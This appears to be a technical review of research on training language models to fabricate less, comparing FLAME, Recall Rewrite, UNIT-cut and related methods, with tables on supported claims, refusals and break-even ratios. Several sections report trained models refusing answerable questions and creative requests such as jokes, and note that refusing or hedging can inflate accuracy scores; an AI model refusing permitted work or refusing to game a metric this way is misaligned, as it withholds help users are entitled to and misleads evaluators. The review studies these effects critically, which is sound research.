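Before building FLAME, Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies both from memory and with the help of retrieved documents. Evidence supported 39% of the claims in the biographies written from memory and 55% of the claims in those written with documents. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was slightly less accurate than the other, scoring 35.7% against 37.9%.

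With 183 people in the test, a two-point difference could easily be chance. The gap was much wider under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The score fell to 23.5% when the preferred answer came from retrieval and the rejected one from memory, and rose to 41.6% when both answers came from memory and a fact-checker chose the better one.

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested the source of the training text separately from the way they filtered it. They used three chat models of about 7 billion parameters and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. For each subject, they had one human-written text from Wikipedia and ten texts written by the model itself. A language model split every text into claims. The researchers dropped some of them, and another language model merged the rest into a new training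 text.

They chose the claims in two ways. One was a document filter, which kept a claim if the Wikipedia article supported it. The other was a probe, a small classifier that used the numbers the model computed internally at the last token of a claim to predict whether the claim was supported.

The filters removed different amounts of text, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so Newman and colleagues cut all versions of a text to the number of claims in the shortest one. As a control, they also trained on the model's own text with the claims picked at random. The table gives the percentage of the models' claims about new subjects that Wikipedia supported.

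| | No further training | Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text, probe filter | Own text, random claims | Own text, document filter | Own text, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | | | | |
| Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| **Plots** | | | | | | |
| Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
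| Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| **Medical terms** | | | | | | |
| Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

(The dash marks a case where the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia text, which left nothing to train on.)

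The Wikipedia text and the model's own text after the document filter both consist of supported claims, but the model is more likely to know the claims it wrote itself. Training on its own claims gave better results than training on the Wikipedia text in all nine cases, by 4 to 33 points. Familiarity also seems to matter within the Wikipedia text, where keeping only the claims that the probe accepted raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points.

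More surprisingly, training on randomly chosen claims beat training on Wikipedia text in six of the nine cases. Fewer than half of each model's claims were supported before this training, so most of the randomly chosen ones were probably false. For Llama 2, training on accurate plot summaries lowered the share of supported claims from 47% to 26%.

Removing unsupported claims from the model's own text raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points over the random selection. But when a model writes from memory, its false claims are often guesses, so a filter that removes falsehoods also removes many claims about things the model doesn't know. This comparison therefore can't show whether the gain came from truth or familiarity.

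### What else could explain the gap

The probe outperformed the document filter in every case, by 0.1 to 8 points, although the text it selected was less accurate. Newman and colleagues conclude that a model's own beliefs are a better guide than outside documents. But they trained the probe on the document filter's labels for a few hundred other subjects, so it learned to predict what Wikipedia would support. It may have done this partly by favoring vague claims. In a sample of biography claims the filters disagreed on, those that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. A model trained on statements like "she was an American politician" will make fewer mistakes than one trained on election dates, even if each biography contains the same number of claims.

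Repetition may have widened the gap between the two sources of text. Newman and colleagues had only one Wikipedia text for every ten the model wrote, and they report training on the Wikipedia texts for ten times as many steps to compensate. If they mean that literally, the model saw each Wikipedia text about a hundred times as often as each of its own. Even with equal numbers of steps, it would have seen each one ten times as often. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts do most of their damage after many passes, so some of the harm from Wikipedia text could come from the repetition. Training for many passes does happen in practice, though. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT SFT models for 16 epochs, even though they had begun to overfit after one.

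Refusals explain little of the difference for Mistral's biographies. The model declined 27% of requests after training on Wikipedia text, 28% after training on its own text with the document filter, and 29% with the probe. Brevity matters much more in comparisons with the untrained model, whose biographies averaged 63 claims, compared with 10 to 13 after training. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 53.4% with random claims, so about half of the total improvement to 76.6% came without selecting for truth or familiarity.

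Two other results support the view that familiarity matters. The gains from the probe were generally largest for subjects that seldom appear in a public collection of web text, which stood in for the models' own pretraining data. They also carried over to other kinds of text. After training on plot summaries selected by the probe, 69% of the claims in Mistral's biographies were supported. Plot summaries contain almost nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have changed how it answers rather than what it knows. (It also refused 45% of the requests.)

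All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards. They had already been through chat training, whereas a data builder usually starts from a base model. Each also learned only one kind of text at a time.

### Changing only the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues used a base model and ordinary chat demonstrations, which is closer to the data builder's situation. They made three versions of the OpenAssistant data from the same prompts. Of the claims that need stored knowledge, the model knew all in the first version, half in the second, and none in the third. Each version had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

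For example, the dark matter answer has seven known claims and one unknown claim, the 85% figure. The fully known version would keep the seven known claims. The half-known version would keep the figure and one known claim chosen at random, and the wholly unknown version would keep only the figure.

They then tested each model on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, the broader set of 500 real-world entities.

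| Known share of claims | Claims per training answer | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

Raising the share of known claims from none to half made almost no difference to accuracy, while raising it from half to all increased accuracy by 12 points on biographies and 6 on WildHalu. If each unknown claim did a fixed amount of harm, accuracy with the half-known data should have been near the midpoint of the other two results.

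One possible reason is that a model learns to guess from a moderate number of unfamiliar claims, and further ones add little. Another is that the model can learn when to refuse from the fully known data, because every ordinary answer there draws on facts it has and the 302 refusals stand out. In the half-known data, some ordinary answers are as unfamiliar as the topics the model is trained to refuse, much as in the control that Kang and colleagues trained on refusals unrelated to what the model knew. The jump in refused biographies from 13 to 214 fits this explanation. It also means that the 51.8% covers people who are easier to write about, since the model presumably refused many of the obscure ones.

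Becker and colleagues also didn't control for the length of the training answers. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the fully known answers were the longest, and longer answers usually bring more errors. A more serious limitation is that they tested nothing between 50% and 100% known. A builder would start with the original OpenAssistant answers, and the model knew about 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims in those. SFT on them gave 36.0% on biographies, no better than the wholly unknown data, but the original answers lacked the 302 refusals, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

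The experiment's design left little variation in how true the examples were, because all three versions drew on the same human answers and nobody filtered them for accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that familiarity affects fabrication in this model, but it can't show whether familiarity matters more than truth.

### Why FLAME helped once and failed later

FLAME relies most on familiarity, because it trains on whatever the base model writes in reply to factual prompts. When Lin and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 70B, the model scored 49.5% on biographies, compared with 44.7% when trained on human answers. The score also rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on factual prompts from a standard chat benchmark, but it was almost unchanged on a third set, FAVA, where it went from 54.4% to 54.2%. With a few sample biographies in its prompt, the base model scored 53.1% on biographies, higher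 than either fine-tuned version.

Becker and colleagues found no benefit from FLAME when they compared it with the other matching methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. In the last column of the table, every refusal counts as fully correct.

| Training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: score with refusals as correct |
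|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 3 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 | 76.4 |

The most likely reason for the different outcomes is model size. With sample biographies in the prompt, Llama 2 70B scored 53% and Llama 2 7B only 39%. A 4-billion-parameter model may well guess more often than the 70B one, in which case FLAME would train it on more of its own guesses. The data is a less likely reason, since both groups used English OpenAssistant prompts, about 3,200 and 3,468 respectively. The choice of measure matters a little. On WildHalu, FLAME and standard SFT had the same average score per answer, 74.4, but FLAME had a lower share of supported claims. Testing the effect of size would require running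 FLAME on models of different sizes from the same family.

FLAME's failure isn't strong evidence against matching, because a claim that the model wrote once may still be a guess. Checking the model's answers against Wikipedia helps. Evidence Rewrite without its longer second draft reached 37.8% on biographies and 79.2% on WildHalu, compared with FLAME's 34.0% and 73.0%. Like Newman and colleagues' document filter, the check removes both false claims and many guesses, so it's unclear which removal accounts for the gain.

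UNIT-cut is the best evidence in this comparison that familiarity matters, because it selects claims by the model's confidence and never checks whether they are true. Accuracy on biographies rose by nine points without more refusals, and the number of supported claims stayed almost the same.

### When a refusal counts as a correct answer

FActScore, a common measure for long answers, is the average share of supported claims per answer. Becker and colleagues follow earlier work in giving a refusal full marks. Write $r$ for the share of requests that a model refuses and $s$ for its average score on the rest. The overall score is then

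$$F = r + (1 - r)\,s$$

A model that refuses every request scores 100%. Recall Rewrite refused 252 of the 500 biographies, so $r$ is 0.504, and its score of 76.4 implies that $s$ is only about 52%. For the model trained on the original answers, $s$ is about 34%. If that model had refused 252 people at random and answered no better than before, it would have scored

$$0.504 + 0.496 \times 0.336 \approx 0.67$$

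Refusals alone could account for about 33 points of Recall Rewrite's 42-point lead on this measure. Becker and colleagues warn against treating the score as evidence of more factual writing at equal coverage.

The share of supported claims excludes refusals, but this solves only part of the problem, because a model can still raise its share by skipping the hardest subjects. The fairest comparison covers only the subjects that both models describe. Based on the average claim counts for those subjects on WildHalu, about 79% of claims were supported after training on the original answers and 84% after Recall Rewrite. Avoiding hard subjects can't explain this five-point gain, but the gain is much smaller than the lead on biographies.

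A model also has to refuse the right questions. Becker and colleagues tested this with UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented concepts. The refusal rates below are calculated from their precision (the share of refusals that were right) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions refused).

| | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
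|---|---|---|
| **Invented concepts** | | |
| Original answers | 44% | 12% |
| Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% |
| **Ordinary questions with an invented noun swapped in** | | |
| Original answers | 51% | 24% |
| Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more often whether or not the question had an answer. On the questions with swapped nouns, correct refusals rose by 28 points and mistaken ones by 23. The model got slightly better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but mostly it just refused more. Giving every refusal full marks hides this, because refusing a question about a real person scores as high as refusing one about an invented concept.

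### An experiment that would settle it

An experiment comparing truth with familiarity would have to vary them separately. It would need four versions of the training answers: true claims the model knows, true claims it doesn't know, false claims it holds firmly, and false claims it doesn't hold. The attribution of the Beatles lyric to U2 would be an example of a firmly held false claim. If training on unknown true claims led to more fabrication on new subjects than training on firmly held false ones, familiarity would matter more than truth for the habit of guessing.

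All four versions would need the same prompts, number of claims and number of passes through the data, and a similar level of detail. Newman and colleagues' results could partly reflect differences in detail and repetition. One set of runs should include no refusals in the training data, so that any gain has to come from better answers, and another should include the same refusals in every version.

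A data builder with a large current model would also want results for finer steps than 0, 50 and 100% known. A larger model probably knows more of what people write in demonstrations, so the practical choice may be between answers that are 95% known and answers that are fully known. Removing the last 5% would still be worthwhile if the first few unknown claims cause most of the harm, but a builder could leave them in if the harm depends on how many there are.

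The experimenter should test every model on the same subjects twice, once with refusals allowed and once with an instruction to answer regardless. Comparing the two results could show whether a model had learned to answer more accurately or only to refuse more often. The experimenter should then test the models again after the developer's usual reinforcement learning.

False demonstrations would still be unacceptable even if familiar examples clearly made a model more accurate on new subjects. A model trained to credit the lyric to U2 might write more accurate biographies than one trained on unfamiliar truths, but it would still give the wrong answer about the song. The experimenter should therefore score answers about facts in the training data separately from answers about new subjects.

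## How much correct information matched demonstrations remove

Recall Rewrite classified 8,199 claims in the OpenAssistant answers as unknown to Qwen3-4B-Base, which is 20.6% of the claims that need stored knowledge. Becker and colleagues count the other 56,102 claims, of every kind, as retained. But that count includes claims from the 302 of 3,467 answers that the editor replaced with a refusal. The remaining 3,165 answers average 16.5 claims each, or about 52,200 in total. So the pipeline also removed roughly 3,900 claims that it had not classified as unknown, which brings the loss to about 19% of all claims.

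The loss is very uneven. The pipeline removed no claims from 1,127 of the remaining answers, and the median answer kept 97% of its characters. Programming answers were affected most. Of the answers replaced with refusals, 31% contained code, compared with 14% of the answers that remained.

Some of the removed claims were probably false, since the pipeline never checked the volunteers' answers against outside evidence, so we can't tell from the training data how much correct information a user loses. To measure that, we have to count the correct claims the trained models write.

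### True claims lost for each false claim avoided

Becker and colleagues report the number of supported claims each model made and their share of the total, which is enough to calculate the number of false claims. On WildHalu, the set of 500 real-world entities, the model trained on the original answers made 8,059 supported claims, 76.6% of its total. It therefore made about 10,520 claims, of which about 2,460 were false.

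Let $b$ be the good that a true claim does and $h$ the harm that a false one does. Write $T_0$ and $F_0$ for the true and false claims after training on the original answers, and $T_1$ and $F_1$ for those after matching. Matching pays if the harm avoided exceeds the good given up:

$$h\,(F_0 - F_1) > b\,(T_0 - T_1) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{h}{b} > \frac{T_0 - T_1}{F_0 - F_1}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. For Recall Rewrite, it is about 1.5 (1,902/1,307) on WildHalu and about 0.36 (2,500/7,001) on biographies.

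| Training answers | WildHalu: true | WildHalu: false | Break-even | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,059 | 2,460 | – | 5,061 | 9,000 | – |
| UNIT-cut | 8,111 | 1,880 | no loss | 5,043 | 6,140 | 0.01 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 1,950 | 0.4 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 0.35 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 1,155 | 1.5 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 0.36 |

Becker and colleagues do not report the false-claim figures or the break-even ratios, which are calculated from the published table. The ratios treat every true claim as equally useful and assume that a refusal does no harm beyond withholding claims. They also leave out claims that the fact-checker could neither confirm nor refute. If many of those were fabrications about obscure subjects, matching would look better than it does here.

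The same calculation for OLMo 3 7B gives similar ratios, about 1.4 on WildHalu and 0.33 on biographies.

Some researchers already assume a ratio close to 1.5. When Kang and colleagues scored texts for their reward model, they gave 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. On that scale, the original answers and Recall Rewrite score nearly the same on WildHalu, with about 8,730 and 8,850 points respectively.

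The choice is much easier for biographies. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the model trained on the original answers comes out about 3,900 claims worse than a model that refuses every request, while Recall Rewrite comes out about 570 better. Matching clearly helps, but even with it, a 4-billion-parameter model's biographies of obscure people are barely worth having. If a false claim does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a true one does good, it would be better to refuse every request.

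UNIT-cut removed about 580 false claims on WildHalu and 2,860 on biographies while the number of true claims stayed about the same, so it seems to involve almost no trade-off. Recall Rewrite would be preferable to UNIT-cut on WildHalu only if a false claim did about 2.7 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

In their own tests on two models, however, Wu and colleagues, who devised UNIT-cut, found that gains in truthfulness came with losses in informativeness. They attribute the trade-off to rare details in the fine-tuning data, which they say make a model's answers more informative but less accurate. The two findings may be compatible, because a count of true claims doesn't measure how informative each one is. For example, "She was a politician" counts as much as a claim that gives the date of her election.

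A small model can make more true claims and fewer false ones at the same time. Alibaba's own chat version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 did both on WildHalu compared with the model trained on the original answers, making 8,722 true claims and about 1,430 false ones. Alibaba also used different data and further training stages, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

### Refusals were the better bargain

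Recall Rewrite's model lost true claims in two ways, by refusing requests and by writing shorter answers. Becker and colleagues give average counts for the subjects that both models described, so the two losses can be estimated separately. The figures are approximate because the averages are rounded.

| | True claims lost | False claims avoided | True lost per false avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WildHalu** | | | |
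| Shorter answers | 1,470 | 840 | 1.7 |
| Refusals | 470 | 460 | 1.0 |
| **Biographies** | | | |
| Shorter answers | 1,090 | 1,880 | 0.6 |
| Refusals | 1,410 | 5,130 | 0.3 |

On both sets, refusals removed fewer true claims for each false one than the other cuts did, despite examples like Lovenox. On biographies, this is because the matched model mostly refused to describe people whom the model trained on the original answers got wrong. That model wrote biographies of 248 of the people the matched model refused to describe, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. Only one of the 248 biographies, of the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly right, with 39 true claims and 13 false.

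The true claims lost this way are often of little use. Becker and colleagues note that the fact-checker accepts generic statements, such as that a singer has released several albums, even when the singer is fictitious.

Across WildHalu, the matched model's shorter answers left out more true claims than false ones, though some left out only errors. When asked about the Brandenburg Gate, the model trained on the original answers wrongly wrote that the gate was made of white marble and commemorated the Peace of Westphalia. The matched model omitted both claims, and the fact-checker found 11 true claims in its answer and no false ones. Matching makes this model guess less often, but its remaining guesses are no more reliable. In 78 of the 444 cases where both models answered, the matched model made more false claims than the other model. For example, it wrongly described Glaceon, a Pokémon, as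 having wings.

### Needless refusals

On UnknownBench, Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. On all three sets of questions, a smaller share of its refusals was correct.

| Unanswerable questions | Refusals that were right, original answers | Refusals that were right, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 83.1% | 74.0% |
| Invented concepts | 79.0% | 71.4% |
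| Invented nouns swapped in | 67.7% | 62.6% |

After Recall Rewrite, 26% to 37% of the model's refusals were to answerable questions. The result was worst for false premises, where the model refused 64.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 56.6%, but also refused about 11 more of every 100 answerable ones, so its overall accuracy fell slightly.

A question can have an answer that the model doesn't know, though, and refusing it then is sensible. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, propose measures that take this into account by comparing the same model before and after training. Their over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model used to answer correctly that it now refuses. Their prudence score starts from questions the model did not answer correctly either before or after training, and gives the share it now refuses. They combine the two as

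$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{\text{prudence}} + 1 - S_{\text{over-conservativeness}}\big)$$

A model that refuses everything scores one half, and so does a model that never refuses. The truthfulness measure that Dong and colleagues use for FAITH counts correct answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones, so refusing a known question also scores zero, as a wrong answer does. That corrects FActScore's overly favorable scoring of refusals, but a model that knows about Lovenox scores no better for refusing to describe it than for describing it falsely.

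Some needless refusals have nothing to do with facts. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts for testing whether a model follows format instructions, such as including a placeholder in square brackets. Recall Rewrite's model refused 30 of them, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps, along with some opinion questions. On those 30, it met the instructions 13.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on the original answers. On prompts where its answer contained no refusal phrase, the two models did about equally well.

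Becker and colleagues trace this to the training data, where the editor had refused requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" and one to draw a cat in a hat using text characters. The model seems to have learned to decline creative tasks. These refusals prevent almost no fabrication, so they make the model less useful for almost no benefit. The claim counts above don't capture this loss because a joke contains few claims. Most of these refusals come from the editing step, so skipping it for creative prompts, as FLAME does, would probably avoid most of them.

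### How strict the filter should be

A builder can choose how much evidence a claim needs before it counts as known. Becker and colleagues trained a model at each of five evidence thresholds, fixing the number of refusals in the training data at 100 so that the models would differ mainly in the filter. The second column below shows how many answers the editor would have turned into refusals if that number had not been fixed, calculated from the number of answers it kept.

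| Rule for counting a claim as known | Answers refused by the editor | Claims per remaining answer | WildHalu: true / false | Biographies: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore contradictions | 194 | 16.9 | 6,877 / 1,670 | 3,870 / 5,090 |
| Accept one supported question | 256 | 16.9 | 6,603 / 1,560 | 3,854 / 5,110 |
| Default | 302 | 16.5 | 6,006 / 1,250 | 2,989 / 3,820 |
| Allow no contradictions | 590 | 14.9 | 5,312 / 990 | 2,802 / 2,880 |
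| Require two supporting answers to each of three questions | 686 | 13.9 | 5,206 / 1,120 | 3,198 / 3,220 |

On WildHalu, stricter rules remove more true claims for each additional false claim they remove. Moving from the most lenient rule to the default removes about 2.1 true claims for each false one. Moving from the default to allowing no contradictions removes about 2.7. Requiring more supporting answers instead removes more than 6, so that rule is hard to justify for this kind of question.

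Biographies don't follow the pattern. The rule that requires the most support produced slightly more true claims than the default and about 600 fewer false ones. That could be chance, but it fits the general picture that a strict rule removes few true claims on subjects where the model is already mostly wrong.

The number of refusals in the training data is a separate choice. With the default filter, going from 100 refusals to the full 302 removed about 1,820 false claims and 430 true ones from the biographies. On WildHalu it removed no true claims. The extra refusals improve results on factual questions with little loss of correct information, but the full 302 also include the refused jokes.

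### Keeping the claim and flagging it

One possible way to avoid the trade is to keep uncertain claims in the answer and flag them. Wu and colleagues' second method, UNIT-ref, trains a model to do this. The 85% figure for dark matter would stay in the answer with a warning, and the reader could decide what to do with it.

Flagging the right claims is difficult. UNIT-ref's flags picked out false claims barely better than chance, and even the upper bound Wu and colleagues give was rarely above 65%. One likely reason is that a model can be unsure of a true claim and confident in a false one, such as that U2 wrote a Beatles lyric.

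Flags also have to be fairly accurate before they help a reader who skips flagged claims. Suppose the model trained on the original answers flagged 65% of its false claims on WildHalu and mistakenly flagged 35% of its true ones. It would flag about 1,600 false claims and 2,820 true ones. A reader who skipped them all would lose about 1.8 true claims for each false one avoided, which is slightly worse than Recall Rewrite. If the flags were placed at random, the reader would lose 3.3. A more accurate model would have a larger share of its flags on true claims.

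A reader who checks flagged claims does better, because the information is still there. In the same example, 36% of the flagged claims would be false, compared with 23% of all claims, so the flags would save some effort but still leave many claims to check. Someone asking a chatbot about a landmark is unlikely to check them.

Other methods match the hedge more closely to how often the model is right. Yang and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and write the demonstration based on how many are correct. For a question about a dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings* that the model got right three times in ten, one version's example answer says "I'm not completely sure about this" and then names Gimli. Another version makes ten demonstrations, three that name Gimli and seven that refuse to answer. Both versions keep a correct answer that a strict filter would delete.

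*LoGU* (2025) trains a model to hedge claim by claim in long answers, first with SFT and then with DPO. It reports better accuracy and fewer fabrications on three sets of long-form questions, with answers as comprehensive as before. If hedged claims still inform the reader, this would reduce fabrications without removing correct information. But if a test leaves hedged claims out of its accuracy score, a model can raise that score by hedging more, much as it can by refusing more. The fair test is whether hedged claims are false much more often than the others, and UNIT-ref did poorly on that.

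### Where silence costs most and where fabrication does

The break-even ratios show how harmful a false claim has to be for matched demonstrations to break even. The actual harm depends on what the reader does with the claim, which neither WildHalu nor the biographies measure. Dong and colleagues say fabrication is especially risky in legal, educational and clinical uses, but they too test their method on trivia, science questions and web searches.

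The case for withholding information is clearest for biographies of obscure people. A false biography can damage someone's reputation, readers have few ways to notice the errors, and the small models tested here get most of the details wrong. Matching is worthwhile here if a false claim does more than about a third as much harm as a true claim does good.

On medical questions, matched demonstrations can remove correct information, but they can also prevent false claims. The refusal to describe Lovenox withheld correct information from someone who may have needed it. Monocle3 is a software tool for analyzing gene activity in single cells, but the model trained on the original answers called it a brain implant for Parkinson's disease and described how surgeons fit it. The fact-checker found 18 false claims in that answer. The matched model identified the software correctly and made no claim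 that the checker judged false. Two examples can't show which kind of error is more common in medicine, but these suggest that a subject's familiarity matters more than its field.

There is no comparable evidence here for legal questions. A plausible guess is that they resemble obscure biographies when they depend on a particular case or deadline, since a reader given the wrong deadline can lose a claim, while a reader given none would look it up. A model is more likely to be right about general principles that appear in many textbooks, and the reader would lose more if it left them out.

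How the information is withheld also matters in medicine and law. Readers who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but a shortened answer looks complete. About three quarters of the true claims that Recall Rewrite's model lost on WildHalu were lost through shortened answers. If its answer about Lovenox had described how the drug prevents clots but omitted that it can cause bleeding, every claim could have been true, and the patient would have had no reason to ask what was missing.

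## Whether matched demonstrations must be rebuilt for each model

The matched answer about dark matter leaves out the 85% figure because Qwen3-4B-Base can't recall it. If a developer reuses that answer to train a later model that does recall the figure, the user still misses a fact, but the omission no longer prevents a guess. Yang and colleagues note that people usually decide whether an answer is harmless, whereas whether a question is known depends on the model. A label for what one model knows may therefore be wrong for the next, although developers can reuse harmlessness labels across many models.

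One of their test sets, for example, contains 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which they designed so that the model would have no knowledge of them. After one kind of honesty training, a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters rightly refused 86% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model pretrained on more recent text has probably read some of those papers, so training it to refuse the same questions would teach it to deny what it knows.

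### What outdated data teach a model

In the argument from imitation, the demonstrator knows a fact that the model lacks, so the model learns to guess. Outdated matched demonstrations create the opposite mismatch, because they express ignorance of facts the model knows. SFT trains the model to reproduce them, so it learns to disregard what it knows.

A refusal does this directly by making "I don't know" more likely and the correct answer less likely. An omission does it less directly. If the later model would have defined dark matter and then given the 85% figure, the shortened demonstration trains it to stop after the definition.

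How the model generalizes from the data depends on how its knowledge compares with the earlier model's. If it knows everything the earlier model knew and more, the refusals in the data will mostly concern facts it knows less well. It can predict these refusals fairly well by refusing whenever a fact isn't very familiar, so it becomes too cautious. If each model knows things the other doesn't, the data will include some claims the new model doesn't know and withhold some that it does. The new model then learns both to guess and to withhold what it knows, and a developer who tests it may underestimate its knowledge.

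*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that set a minimum for how far labels built for one model would mismatch another in the same family. The researchers asked each chat model every TriviaQA question ten times. If all ten answers were right, they used one as the demonstration, and otherwise they used a fixed refusal. By that rule, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 knew 45.1% of the test questions. After training on labels from its own answers, the 70-billion-parameter version got 57.8% right and refused another 10.8% that it had known, so it could answer about 68.6%. Even if those included every question the smaller model knew, the larger model could answer at least another 23.5% of the test questions, all of which the smaller model's labels would pair with refusals. Those questions would account for more than two fifths of the refusals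 in the smaller model's labels.

Labels can also become outdated during a single training run. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the questions it answered most correctly and confidently in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model improved on 69% of the questions where its correctness had started below 0.5, but the refusal labels still reflected what it knew before training. Some improvements may have been too small to count as knowing the answer, so the share of labels that became wrong was probably lower than 69%.

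### Training one model on another's refusals

Cheng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on refusal data built for two other chat models of about the same size, Mistral and Baichuan 2. In the table, a truthful response is either a correct answer or a refusal when the model didn't know the answer. The two refusal columns are calculated from the published results.

| Refusal data built for | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Truthful responses |
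|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 43% | 84% | 74.8% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 3.3% | 61% | 92% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan 2 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 81% | 97% | 61.9% |

When trained on Baichuan's data, Llama 2 refused to answer four out of five questions it knew the answer to. Prompting the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know made 66.9% of its responses truthful. Training on Mistral's data was only two points better than prompting, and training on Baichuan's data was worse.

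Cheng and colleagues conclude that refusal data must be specific to the model. But they also point out that the borrowed sets contained many refusals, which would make any model refuse more often. To separate that effect from badly aimed refusals, we can borrow a measure from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unknown questions that the model refuses and $F$ the share of known ones. With $z$ converting each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the measure is

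$$d = z(H) - z(F)$$

This rough measure is zero for a model that refuses at random and, under the theory's assumptions, doesn't change when a model only becomes more cautious. For Llama 2, it is about 1.18 with the model's own data, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. This suggests that Llama 2 learned to tell known questions from unknown ones almost as well from Mistral's refusals as from its own, and that the damage came mostly from too much caution. A developer might be able to repair such data by deleting some of the refusals, though the researchers did not try this and it would probably help less with Baichuan's data.

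The borrowed data didn't make Llama 2 guess more, since wrong answers fell in both cases. One likely reason is that the rule for keeping an answer was strict. A fact that Mistral gets right ten times out of ten is probably so well known that Llama 2 learned it too. Longer demonstrations matched by a looser rule could contain more claims that a different model hasn't learned.

There is little other direct evidence on transfer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusal learned through instruction tuning did not transfer well to new domains and model settings, but it doesn't report testing one model's labels on another.

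### How far two models' gaps overlap

Becker and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo 3 7B on the same 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims. Qwen didn't know 8,199 of them (20.6%) and OLMo didn't know 7,685 (19.3%). The totals are similar, but the claims each model didn't know may differ. OLMo's answers supported the claims more often than Qwen's (70.6% against 62.5%) but also contradicted them more often (14.1% against 12.4%), so the totals may be close partly because these differences offset each other.

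Let $V$ be the number of claims unknown to both models. If a developer trained OLMo on the data matched to Qwen, then

$$\text{known claims withheld} = 8{,}199 - V, \qquad \text{unknown claims kept} = 7{,}685 - V$$

If the two models' gaps overlapped as much as possible, the data would leave out only 514 claims that OLMo knows and include none that it doesn't. If they overlapped only by chance, $V$ would be about 1,581, and the data would leave out about 6,600 known claims and include about 6,100 unknown ones, which would defeat the purpose of matching. The real overlap is probably between these extremes, because a fact that few texts mention is hard for any model to learn. Becker and colleagues don't report the overlap, but they released both models' answers, so anyone could count it.

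The count would need a baseline, because the labels can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose a model supports a claim in 70% of its answers and contradicts it in the rest, with each answer independent of the others. The chance that at least one of the two answers to a question contradicts the claim is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. The default rule allows contradictions on at most two of the five questions, so the claim passes with probability

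$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.51^k\, 0.49^{5-k} \approx 0.48$$

Two runs on the same model would give different results for such a claim half the time. Repeating the test on Qwen would show how much of the apparent difference between Qwen and OLMo comes from this noise.

### What matching costs

Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 in API fees to match 3,468 demonstrations to Qwen.

| Step | API cost | Depends on the base model? |
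|---|---|---|
| Splitting answers into claims | $1.98 | No |
| Writing the questions | $27.64 | No |
| Judging the base model's answers | $10.92 | Yes |
| Rewriting the demonstrations | $3.44 | Yes |

Matching costs about 1.3 cents per demonstration, or roughly $12,700 per million at the same length and prices. Matching as many demonstrations as Meta collected from people for Llama 2 would have cost about $350. Longer answers would cost more because the work grows with the number of claims.

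The fees don't include running the base model, which had to produce ten short answers for each knowledge-dependent claim. That came to nearly 400,000 answers for this small collection and would come to about 115 million for a million similar demonstrations.

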